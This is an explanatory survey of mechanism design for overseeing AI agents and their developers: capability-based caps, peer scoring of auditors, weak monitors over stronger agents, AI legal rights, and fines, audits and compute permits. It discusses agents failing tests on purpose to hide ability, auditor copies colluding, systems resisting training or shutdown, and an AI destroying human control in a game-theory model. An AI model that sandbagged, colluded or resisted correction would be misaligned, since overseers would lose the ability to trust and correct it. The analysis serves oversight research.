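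Rewards can support some plans but not others. Suppose an agent that finds software flaws gets 1 from fixing a minor flaw itself, 3 from fixing a severe one, and 0 from reporting either. The designer wants it to fix minor flaws and report severe ones, but can see only whether it fixed or reported a flaw, not how severe the flaw was. No bonus for reporting achieves this, because the bonus would have to be at most 1 to keep the agent from reporting minor flaws and at least 3 to keep it from fixing severe ones. A bonus of 2 would support the opposite plan, fixing severe flaws and reporting minor ones.

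We can test any plan by swapping its actions among different pieces of information in a loop, so that each piece gets the action meant for the next, and adding up the agent's gains before rewards. In the first plan, the agent loses 1 on minor flaws and gains 3 on severe ones when the two actions are swapped, for a total of 2. Rewards cannot remove a positive total, because the agent takes the same set of actions as before and the rewards cancel out. A plan is therefore workable only if no loop gives the agent a positive total.

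Bergemann and colleagues apply the test twice, once within each report to loops of pieces of information, and once across reports to loops of types. They call the result nested cyclical monotonicity. In a loop of types, each type poses as the next and then chooses its best action under the reward schedule it has obtained. The test covers only loops in which every type can imitate the next. A computer can quickly check a given plan this way, but finding the best plan may take far longer.

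### What an evaluation can achieve

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published policies that tie a model's deployment to its measured capabilities. Bergemann and colleagues ask when such a policy works if the model can choose its score.

Suppose an agent buys computing time for jobs. The right amount to spend on a job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 credits, and the agent knows that amount. A biased agent wants to spend a fixed amount more than that. The operator can only set a spending cap, and wants to minimize the average squared difference between what the agent spends and the right amount. A tighter cap limits overspending but also blocks some spending that large jobs need. If the agent's bias is b credits, where b is at most 50, the best cap is 100 − b, or the agent's own limit if that is lower.

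Suppose an agent is equally likely to be weak or strong. The weak type can handle purchases up to 80 credits and the strong type up to 100. One type has a bias of 10 and the other a bias of 40.

| Average squared error | Strong agent is less biased | Strong agent is more biased |
|---|---|---|
| Operator knows each agent's type | 417 | 423 |
| Best policy based on test results | 417 | 468 |
| One cap for both agents | 468 | 468 |

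If the strong agent is less biased, the ideal caps are 90 for the strong agent and 60 for the weak one. The strong agent has no reason to hide its ability, because that would lower its cap. The weak agent would prefer the cap of 90 but cannot pass the test. The operator therefore does as well as if it knew everything.

If the strong agent is the more biased one, the ideal caps are 60 for it and 80 for the weak agent. The strong agent would then fail the test on purpose to get the higher cap. To prevent this, its cap must be at least as high as the weak agent's. The best policy that meets this condition gives both a cap of about 71, which the operator could have set without a test. If bias first rises with ability and then falls, the best policy gives agents of middling ability a common cap and raises it for those that prove very capable.

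The operator therefore has to know whether stronger agents are more or less biased. If it wrongly assumes that they are less biased and sets caps of 60 and 90, the average squared error is 642, slightly worse than with no caps. The policy also works less well if agents can fake ability, for instance because test questions leaked into their training data. In the favourable case, a weak agent that could pass the strong agent's test would raise the error from 417 to 483, which is worse than with a single cap.

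The discouraging result for more biased strong agents holds only if caps are the operator's only tool. A strong and a weak agent can't form a cycle of imitation, because the weak one can't imitate the strong one. By the cycle test, the operator could therefore keep the strong agent honest by giving it a bonus for demonstrating its ability. In the example, the bonus would have to be worth at least 987 to the agent, in the same squared units. A developer that responds to dangerous capabilities only with restrictions gives its model an incentive to hide them.

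### What it is worth to understand an agent

In another application, all agents have the same abilities. Each can spend any amount and so can imitate any other, and the operator has only a belief about the size of an agent's bias. Bergemann and colleagues call an agent more interpretable when the operator's belief about its bias has a smaller variance. As long as no possible bias is too large, one spending cap for everyone does at least as well as any menu of options. A menu does no better because the agents that most need a tight cap also most want a loose one.

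The best single cap is 100 minus the square root of the average squared bias, where the average squared bias equals the squared mean plus the variance. Cutting the squared mean or the variance by the same amount therefore raises the cap equally. Reducing either average bias or uncertainty also makes reducing the other more valuable, because a better-aligned agent gets more freedom, so there is more to protect by understanding it better.

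Interpretability in this sense can also do harm. Suppose one training method always produces a bias of 35, and another produces 15 or 55 with equal probability, so both average 35. Under the best single cap for each method, the average squared error is 653 with the predictable method and 622 with the unpredictable one. The unpredictable method does better because the cap limits the harm when the bias is 55 and keeps the benefit when it is 15.

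This does not mean that inspecting a model can backfire, because the comparison is between two ways of making agents, and the operator does not learn its particular agent's bias in either case. If inspection revealed whether an agent from the second method had a bias of 15 or 55, the operator could set caps of 85 and 50 respectively, and the error would fall from 622 to 507.

### Using agents to discipline one another

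With several agents, an agent's type also includes its beliefs about the other agents' types, its beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that current AI systems may not have such elaborate beliefs, and they treat the model as a benchmark for more strategic systems.

Peer scoring uses those beliefs when nobody can check the truth directly. In a version of their example, two auditors examine a model that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, neither auditor finds a warning sign. If it is unsafe, one of them, chosen at random, finds one. The operator wants both auditors to approve the model only if it is safe, but each auditor prefers to approve it either way.

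An auditor that found nothing gives a 2/3 probability that its partner also found nothing. One that found a warning is certain that its partner found nothing. The operator uses a quadratic score, which is twice the probability that an auditor of the reported type would give to the partner's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of the probabilities it would give to each possible report.

| Auditor's score | Partner reports nothing | Partner reports a warning |
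|---|---|---|
| Auditor reports nothing | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Auditor reports a warning | 1 | −1 |

Suppose an auditor's partner is honest. If the auditor found nothing, its expected score is 5/9 for saying so and 1/3 for inventing a warning. If it found a warning, its expected score is 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Honesty raises the expected score by 2/9 in both cases. The operator then subtracts from the score whatever the auditor itself gains from approving, and allows only the action that the two reports call for. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method can implement any feasible plan if different types always hold different beliefs about their partners and the operator makes the score large enough.

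They also cite experiments by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), who used peer scores to choose training examples for language models and recovered most of the accuracy lost when a model had been trained to deceive. An expert model supplied the probabilities in those experiments, whereas the theory assumes that the operator knows them.

Coupled rewards use competition instead. Suppose two agents each buy computing time for the same kind of job, and the operator knows their biases are equal and opposite but not how large they are. The operator charges each agent 4.5 times the squared difference between their purchases. If one agent wants to spend 20 credits too many and the other 20 too few, they end up spending only 2 too many and 2 too few, and a larger charge would shrink these errors further. Bergemann and colleagues extend this to any pair of biases where one falls as the other rises along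 a known curve. The operator can then infer both biases from the gap between the agents' actions, and the rewards correct for them.

Without such a link, the method can fail completely. If both agents want to spend 20 credits too many, they never disagree, so the charge never applies and both overspend by 20. If one wants to spend 30 too many and the other 10, they overspend by 21 and 19. The charge pulls the agents toward the average of what they want, and that average is right only when their biases cancel.

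### A weak monitor over a stronger agent

A developer may also use a weaker, more trusted model as a monitor to control a stronger one. In the last application, the monitor has its own bias and cannot observe how much a job needs, but it can observe the stronger agent's bias, perhaps by reading that agent's reasoning. Bergemann and colleagues compare three levels of power the operator could give the monitor.

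With permissions, the monitor either lets the agent choose freely or imposes a fixed purchase of 50 credits. With delegation, it sets the range of amounts the agent may spend. With rewards, it sets how the agent's reward varies with the amount spent. Suppose the monitor would like to spend 10 credits too many.

| Operator's average squared error | Agent has no bias | Agent has a bias of 30 |
|---|---|---|
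| Permissions | 0 | 900 |
| Delegation | 27 | 633 |
| Rewards | 100 | 100 |

Under permissions, the monitor approves both agents, since even overspending by 30 credits is better than always spending 50. Under delegation, it caps the biased agent's spending at 90 but also forces the unbiased agent to spend at least 20. Under rewards, it can make either agent spend the amount the monitor wants, which is always 10 credits too many. The operator should choose permissions if the chance of a biased agent is below about 9 per cent, delegation if it is between 9 and 12 per cent, and rewards if it is higher. The operator should give a monitor less power the more biased it is.

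Bergemann and colleagues then show how an operator can get perfect results from a monitor whose bias it does not know, as long as it knows an upper limit on that bias. The monitor may choose only from a menu of reward schedules, one to cancel each bias the agent might have. Each schedule also makes an absurdly large and an absurdly small purchase just attractive enough that the agent chooses one of them only if the monitor has picked the schedule for the wrong bias.

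Suppose the agent's bias is 30 and the monitor, which wants to overspend by 10, reports a bias of 20. On nine jobs out of ten the agent overspends by 10, as the monitor wanted, but on the largest tenth of jobs it buys 180 credits. The monitor's average squared error is 563, compared with 100 if it reports the true bias of 30, so it reports truthfully.

The menu leads to the same outcome whether the monitor lies about the bias or makes a mistake. If an honest monitor misjudges the bias by 10 credits in this example, the agent still buys 180 credits on a tenth of the jobs, and the operator's error is 813. A schedule without the tempting extremes would have limited the error to 100. An operator could use the menu only where it can tolerate the extreme action and trusts the monitor's estimate of the bias.

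### Which results survive without the premises

All these mechanisms assume that the designer commits to its rules. When stronger agents are less biased, the operator has no reason to change the caps of 60 and 90, because it would choose them after seeing the test results anyway. The monitor's menu depends much more on commitment. An operator that saw an agent about to buy 180 credits for a 95-credit job would want to stop it, and a monitor that expected this would have no reason to tell the truth. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows that, in its model, a designer that cannot commit benefits from testing only when the agent has imperfect recall, which can represent an agent that is unsure whether it is facing a test.

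The framework also assumes that rewards are free and unlimited. That is reasonable when the reward is a number in a training program, but not when it is computing time or freedom to act. Peer scoring depends most on this assumption, because the scores must outweigh anything an agent could gain by lying, and they separate types only by the difference in their beliefs. To outweigh a possible gain of 1, the operator in the auditing example would have to multiply the scores by 4.5. If the two types' beliefs differed by only one percentage point, the operator would have to multiply them by 5,000. The results about caps still hold without this assumption, because caps need no rewards.

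An agent may not respond to a reward as the model assumes. If an agent with a bias of 40 gives the correcting reward only half the intended weight, it still overspends by 20. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that training also changes a system's goals. A system that knows it is in training may act to avoid being changed. Reward-based results are unreliable in these cases. Permissions still work if the operator can enforce them, but only against actions the operator knows about.

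The framework lets the designer be unsure which actions an agent can take, but assumes that those actions all come from a known list. Economists have also studied contracts for agents with unlisted options. Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that paying such an agent a fixed share of the output gives the employer the best guarantee. UK AISI notes that his result excludes actions that could severely harm the employer, which matter most here.

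Rewards also have to depend on something that somebody can measure. *alignment as equilibrium design*, a post on the forum LessWrong about incentives as an approach to alignment, says that anyone who wants good behaviour where nobody can check it has to think about how training generalizes, or about a model's "moral character".

Collusion can defeat peer scoring. If both auditors always report that they found nothing, they approve every unsafe model, and each scores 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 when both are honest. Separate auditors would find this pact hard to keep, because either could raise its score to 1 by reporting a warning while the other reported nothing. If the auditors are two copies of one model, one might not be able to break the pact without the other doing the same.

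Even without collusion, the auditors might play the wrong equilibrium. Suppose that, whatever they see, one always reports finding nothing and the other always reports a warning. The first scores 1/9 and would get −1 by switching, while the second scores 1 and would get 7/9. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and in it they reject every model, safe or not. Bergemann and colleagues say they mostly show only that the desired outcome is one equilibrium, and they leave the stronger guarantee that could deter collusion to later work. Their coupled rewards do better because they leave only one equilibrium, and under the monitor's menu, telling the truth is the monitor's only best choice.

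Peer scoring also fails if the operator is wrong about the agents' beliefs. The operator assumed that an auditor that found nothing would be 2/3 confident that its partner found nothing too. If its confidence is actually above 5/6, the auditor does better by inventing a warning. Bergemann and colleagues accept that designers will want mechanisms that depend less on such details.

### Rules that adjust

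The economist Lynne Kiesling objects in her newsletter, Knowledge Problem, that the framework is static. The designer tests an agent once, sets the rules and lets it run. The model has no step that compares the results with a target and corrects the difference, and no one with the authority to revise the rules when circumstances change. Bergemann and colleagues also name the static model as a limitation and suggest studying designers who update a mechanism based on past actions.

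Kiesling bases her alternative on electricity systems she has worked on, in which thermostats, water heaters and car chargers bid for power every few minutes. If demand exceeds supply, the price rises and some devices cut back, which relieves the shortage. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households on Washington State's Olympic Peninsula, those on real-time prices saved 27 per cent on their bills and reduced peak demand by 15 to 17 per cent. An operator could also change the market's rules as conditions changed.

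The trial supports her case for feedback where the harm is congestion, such as when agents share chips. It is weaker evidence for controlling agents that may be misaligned, because an overseer may not see what an agent has done, whereas a meter records every unit of power a heater uses. A reader of the newsletter also pointed out that agents can do irreversible damage well before a market next sets its price.

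Using feedback to revise the rules also conflicts with committing to them. If the overseer tightens an agent's cap whenever it learns that the agent is more capable, a strong agent has a reason to hide its ability, which fixed rules were meant to prevent. To combine feedback with commitment, the overseer has to commit in advance to a procedure for revising the rules, under which an agent is never worse off for showing its ability or admitting a fault than for hiding it.

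### Giving AI systems something to lose

A designer who owns an agent can break any promise to it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the law should make some of those promises binding. It considers future systems about as capable as people, with their own goals. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. If the system shares 40 per cent of the developer's goals, the developer will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, and the system has reason to resist.

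They model this as a prisoner's dilemma. "Attack" means shutting down or reprogramming the AI when humans do it, and destroying human control when the AI does. The payoffs below are invented, and the humans' payoff comes first.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides. Threatening the AI with penalties does not help, because it already expects to be shut down. A promise never to shut it down would not be credible as AI systems grew more powerful, and would help one side only at the other's expense. A peace treaty would be unenforceable, because the victim of a breach could not go to court.

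Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. Humans could then trade computing power for an AI system's work, such as a cure for a disease. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce and would benefit both sides, while an attack would end all future trade.

Let the future trade be worth T to each side. If both sides keep the peace, each gets 3 + T, so peace is an equilibrium once T reaches 2. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into the kind of coordination game that AI developers may face with one another. A side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other will do so with probability at least 1/(T − 1). This threshold is 1/2 when T is 3 and 1/10 when T is 11. The proposal therefore relies on trade being very valuable,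 which Salib and Goldstein expect it to be in the long run.

One objection is that AI systems could use their earnings to become powerful enough to win a conflict. If that raised the payoff from a successful attack from 5 to 10, T would have to reach 7. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans will have something to sell for longer than many expect. Even an AI that is better at every task gains by leaving people the tasks where its advantage is smallest. This does not show that the AI would gain more from trade than from seizing what people own. Salib and Goldstein also argue that an AI with property has something to lose, so the law could deter it with fines, including fines for accumulating power. They do not claim that rights would prevent every conflict.

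The proposal also assumes that the AI wants something it can buy. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, observes that economists use property rights to determine what rewards a person receives, and that giving an AI "property rights" could mean programming it to value the proceeds of an activity. But Salib and Goldstein's AI already has goals, and its developer may not know them. If those goals require no resources that humans would sell, T is zero and the dilemma remains.

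Other critics worry that rights would obstruct safety work. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) warns that if people granted AI systems full humanlike rights, even a safety test might count as a violation. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that legal systems routinely balance conflicting rights. It adds that a procedure for switching off a dangerous system would be no less safe or workable if AI systems had rights than if they were mere objects.

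How well this reply works depends on which rights AI systems are given. A right to enforce contracts still lets an operator test an agent and cap its spending, and could make the operator's promised bonuses believable. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further, proposing that AI systems have inalienable ownership of their own weights and of the compute they need to exist. It argues that a superintelligent system would remain loyal to this arrangement because it would need protection from other AI systems as well as from people. If that is wrong, the operator would already have given up the legal power to retrain the system or cut off its compute.

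## Rules for developers: fines, audits and compute permits

Developers of AI systems respond to incentives too, and they know more about their systems than the governments that regulate them. Unlike an agent running on an operator's chips, a developer may also be able to leave. A rule for developers therefore has to satisfy an incentive constraint, which requires that the developer be better off complying than cheating. If the developer can leave, the rule must also satisfy a participation constraint, which requires that the developer be better off complying than leaving.

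### Complying, cheating and leaving

According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the European Union can fine providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A firm with a turnover of €20 billion can therefore be fined at most €600 million. If the chance of detection is 25 per cent, its expected fine is at most €150 million, so the fine cannot deter a violation worth more than that. A violation worth over €600 million would be profitable even if detection were certain. The maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for small firms, such as 15 per cent for a firm with a turnover of €100 million.

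Suppose, with invented figures in millions of euros, that access to the market is worth 100 to the large firm and complying costs 60. Cheating saves the 60 and brings in another 100, but costs 40 to hide. The firm expects the full fine of 600 with probability 25 per cent if it cheats and 2 per cent if it complies, because regulators make mistakes. In symbols,

`complying = V − C − qF`

`cheating = V + G − H − pF`

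where V is the value of access, C the cost of complying, G the extra gain from cheating, H the cost of hiding it and F the fine. The chance of a fine is q for a firm that complies and p for one that cheats. Leaving is worth 0.

| Change | Complying | Cheating | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 10 | Comply |
| Fine falls to 300 | 34 | 85 | Cheat |
| Fine rises to 2,400 | −8 | −440 | Leave |
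| Detection falls to 12.5% | 28 | 85 | Cheat |
| Detection rises to 50% | 28 | −140 | Comply |
| Wrongful fines rise to 8% | −8 | 10 | Cheat |
| Access is worth only 50 | −22 | −40 | Leave |

With the other figures unchanged, the firm complies only if the fine is between about 522 and 2,000. Below that range it cheats, and above it the risk of a wrongful fine drives even an honest firm away. Better detection deters cheating without driving honest firms away, because it doesn't change the value of complying. Reducing wrongful fines makes complying more attractive relative to cheating or leaving.

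The value of joining an international agreement may depend on who else joins. Suppose it rises steadily from 0, when the agreement covers none of the world's advanced AI capacity, to 200, when it covers all of it. An honest developer then gains by joining only if coverage exceeds 36 per cent. If developers are alike, everyone joining and everyone staying out are both equilibria, which is the same selection problem as in the race between developers.

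These calculations also treat the chance of detection as fixed. As in the inspection game, the chance stays fixed only if the overseer has committed to keep checking.

### What cheating costs under current rules

The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), so tips from outside the office matter. Insiders can report violations through an anonymous inbox, and companies that build on another firm's model can file complaints about that firm.

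In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Providers risk a fine for misleading answers, and the AI Office can evaluate the model if the information is insufficient. Mätzler, who represents some of the providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until August.

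Cheating may cost a developer more in lost sales than in fines. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict access to a model. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. If the firm with a turnover of €20 billion earned a fifth of that in the EU, six months without EU sales would cost it €2 billion in revenue, more than three times the maximum fine.

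The Act binds developers whether or not they have signed the voluntary code of practice that helps them show compliance. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed it. It is less clear that the Commission will carry out its threats. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The prospect of retaliation makes threats to fine American developers less credible. Researchers and civil-society groups therefore urged the Commission to use its powers early, since developers will judge the threat by the first few cases.

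Illinois relies more on compulsory checks than on large penalties. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that developers must hire independent auditors every year if they have over $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditors check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, and state officials receive the full reports. A ban on false statements about catastrophic risk takes effect in January 2027, and the audit requirement begins in 2028.

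Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, which describes the bill as it passed the legislature. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty is 0.015 per cent of revenue. The law's main advantage is that it fixes the rate of checking, so nobody can cut back after a run of clean audits. However, developers choose and pay their auditors, who may hesitate to offend a client, and this is the law's main weakness. The industry group TechNet objected that, without national standards, auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". If TechNet is right, honest developers face a higher risk of wrongful findings, which weakens both constraints.

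Developers can't avoid the Illinois law by moving their offices, because it covers any developer whose models are accessible to people in the state, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. California and New York have similar laws, though New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough. Withdrawing from all three states would be expensive, since legislators quoted in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) estimate that the three make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market.

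The signatories of the voluntary White House accord promised audits but face no penalties, so they risk little by taking part. If we set the fine to zero in the example, complying is worth 40 and cheating 160, however good the audits are. Only a reaction from customers, governments or rivals could offset the 120 gained by cheating.

### Licences that only compliant providers want

Detection is difficult partly because a regulator often sees only a model's results on a sample of tests. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask whether a regulator with only this evidence can get every compliant provider to take part and every non-compliant one to stay out by choice.

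In one licensing scheme, a provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. The licence caps what the provider may charge, depending on its model's test results. Suppose the fee is 10 and the rule requires accuracy above 80 per cent. One licence could let the provider earn 12.5 if its model answers a randomly chosen question correctly and nothing otherwise. At 80 per cent accuracy, the provider expects to earn exactly 10, which only covers the fee, so it profits from entering only if its model is more accurate than that.

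Asking more questions separates good models from bad ones more sharply. For example, permitted earnings could start at the fee and be multiplied by 1.2 for each right answer and by 0.2 for each wrong one. After ten questions, a provider with 90 per cent accuracy would expect permitted earnings of 2.6 times its fee, and one with 70 per cent accuracy would expect 0.35 times.

Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable menu exists exactly when the non-compliant distributions of test results form a closed, convex set. Convexity means that any random mixture of non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. Many sensible rules don't meet this condition. For example, a rule might require a model to be more than 80 per cent accurate for each of two groups of users. A model that scores 95 per cent for the first group and 70 for the second fails, as does a model with the reverse scores. But a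 provider that picks one of the two at random for each question scores 82.5 per cent for both groups and passes.

No menu can treat all three cases correctly, because under any licence the mixture's expected earnings are the average of what the two models would earn separately. If neither model can recover the fee, the mixture can't either, so the regulator must exclude a compliant provider or admit a non-compliant one. Checklists often have this problem, because failing any one item makes a provider non-compliant. To avoid it, a regulator can ban the mixtures as well, or replace the checklist with a weighted average.

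Singh and colleagues treat the mixture as a loophole because the provider has improved neither model. Whether it is one depends on the purpose of the rule. If the regulator cares only about how often each group gets a right answer, the mixture improves on both models.

One test of the licences used image classifiers that had to tell land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, 95 per cent of the water birds appeared against water, so an ordinary model tended to rely on the background. That model did not earn back its fee of 15, while a model trained to resist this shortcut reached the earnings cap of 250. In a simulation of a fairness rule that allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between groups, providers took part only when their gap was about 0.45 or less, so some compliant providers were also kept out.

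The scheme assumes that providers care only about their expected earnings under the licence. In the one-question example, a provider that also gained 1 from being in the market, perhaps through a lead over rivals, would enter with any accuracy above 72 per cent. The licences also cannot screen out a model that detects a test and behaves differently afterwards.

### Tradable limits on computation

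In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose limiting computation, mainly to save energy and help smaller companies compete. A governing body would give large companies free annual allowances for the computing power they use to run models for customers. Companies could save or trade their allowances, and those that exceeded them would pay heavy penalties. Training would remain unlimited, so the scheme would not directly slow the race to build more capable models.

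The number of allowances a company gets depends on how much computation it does and on an efficiency benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is 1 unit of power per unit of computation, and two companies each do 100 units of computation. Each gets 100 allowances. One company needs 0.8 units of power per unit of computation, so it can sell 20 allowances. The other needs 1.25, so it must buy 25 or cut back.

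To predict how much computation a company will do, Bornstein and Bedi assume that it maximizes

`−x⁻ᵏ − ax`

Here x is the amount of computation, the first term is the model's remaining error, k determines how fast computation reduces that error, and a is the cost per unit of computation. Without a cap, the company's best choice of x is (k/a) to the power 1/(k + 1). If a permit for one unit of computation trades at a price b, the best choice becomes (k/(a + b)) to the same power. With k and a both equal to 1 and b equal to 3, the company cuts its computation from 1 to 1/2. The permit price affects even a company that gets its permits for free, because using a permit means giving up the chance to sell it.

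Computation falls only if allowances have a positive price, which Bornstein and Bedi take as given. In a market, the price would depend on how many allowances the governing body issued. If all companies were like the one in the example, the price would be 3 only if each received enough allowances for half a unit. If each received enough for a full unit, allowances would be worthless and no company would cut back.

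Bornstein and Bedi also show that a company with enough allowances can be better off under the scheme than without it. In their example, at a price of 3, the company needs allowances for more than 2/3 of a unit. But in their model the companies cannot all be better off at once, because one company's income from selling allowances is another's expense, and all of them do less computation than they would freely choose. The case for the cap therefore depends on benefits outside the model, such as lower emissions.

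Free allowances are meant to satisfy the participation constraint, since companies might move abroad if they had to buy all their allowances. But a company that cuts its computation now may receive fewer free allowances later, which weakens its reason to cut. The incentive constraint still requires monitoring. If allowances cost 3 per unit and the chance of detection is 25 per cent, the penalty for each unit over the limit must exceed 12.

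### Letting stakeholders release the compute

In Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, the people affected by an AI agent decide how much compute it gets. In each period, verified individuals spend a special currency to support or oppose the agent's operation. The agent itself has none. Each side's strength is

`S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²`

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual contributions. This formula, borrowed from a method for funding public projects, rewards broad support. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, five supporters contribute 4 each and one opponent contributes 36. The opponent has spent more, but the supporters' strength is (5 × 2)² = 100 and the opponent's is only 36.

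An AI agent may run if an outside body has certified it as safe, support for it reaches a minimum level, and that support exceeds opposition by a large enough margin. Starting an agent requires at least as large a margin as keeping it running. A larger margin releases more compute, up to a safety ceiling that no amount of support can raise. The decision is issued as a signed licence that the chips check, so the agent stops when its compute budget runs out. Whoever controls the signing key therefore ultimately controls whether the agent runs and how much compute it gets.

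The company that deploys the agent also posts a bond. If investigators confirm that a licensed agent harmed its opponents, the bond goes to them. In return, the company's liability is limited to the bond while the agent stays within its licence, but is unlimited outside it. This limit gives the company a reason to take part, but it also weakens its incentive to be careful. With a bond of 50 and harm of 500, the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage.

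Chandra and colleagues prove that the agent runs exactly when the breadth-weighted support people are willing to give meets these thresholds. The theorem assumes that people know one another's valuations, and it covers only equilibria that no group would want to overturn. Chandra and colleagues have not tested the scheme with people or agents.

The formula also makes false identities valuable. If the opponent in the example split the same 36 among nine identities, the opposition's strength would rise from 36 to 324. Chandra and colleagues assume that a separate system prevents this. They leave open the harder problem that the agent might win over real people. If it persuaded five more people to contribute 1 each, its support would rise from 100 to 225, while total contributions would rise only from 20 to 25.

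The proposal covers only agents with an identifiable community, reversible effects and verifiable outcomes, such as one that allocates a city's electricity. Chips can confirm which model ran and how much compute it used, but people still have to judge whether the model did harm. The outside safety limit has to govern catastrophic risks.

### When a new model changes the regulator's choice

A rule that works well with the models now available may work badly after the next release. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, studied this using records of about 80,000 games of bargaining, trade and persuasion, in which 13 language models made 587,000 decisions. As in Madmon and Tennenholtz's bargaining example, Alice and Bob each choose one of the available models to act for them. A regulator works out the Nash equilibria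 of that choice under 8 or 12 sets of market rules and picks the rules that give the fairest or most efficient result. The researchers then added one model to the available set and repeated the calculation. They did this for more than 50,000 additions in each type of game and for each of the regulator's two goals.

In the leading example, Alice initially gets a payoff of 0.49 and Bob 0.50, and fairness is at its maximum of 1. Alice then releases a new model. Under the old rules she would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules that give a fairness of 0.99. Nobody uses the new model under those rules, but its release has still raised Alice's payoff to 0.52 and lowered Bob's to 0.46.

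Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. It accounted for up to about three in ten of the cases in which a release helped one side and hurt the other. After 43 to 53 per cent of releases, the rules the regulator had chosen were no longer the best.

Giving the regulator the power to ban one model made the effect more common. In bargaining, when the regulator wanted fairness, the effect's share of these cases rose from 25.0 to 40.6 per cent. In persuasion, when the regulator wanted efficiency, it rose from 18.3 to 35.7 per cent. A new release can change both the rules the regulator prefers and the model it prefers to ban, which need not be the new one. The effect eventually became less common as the regulator gained the power to ban more models.

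The study shows that the effect can arise with real models' payoffs, but not how often developers could exploit it. The models are old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the releases are hypothetical. The definition counts opposing changes of any size, so some may be trivial. When a game had several equilibria, the researchers averaged the results, although real players would reach only one. They also assumed a regulator that knows every payoff and changes the rules after each release. A slower regulator would be harder to manipulate this way, but in the leading example it would have to accept the lower fairness of 0.976 while Alice used her new model.
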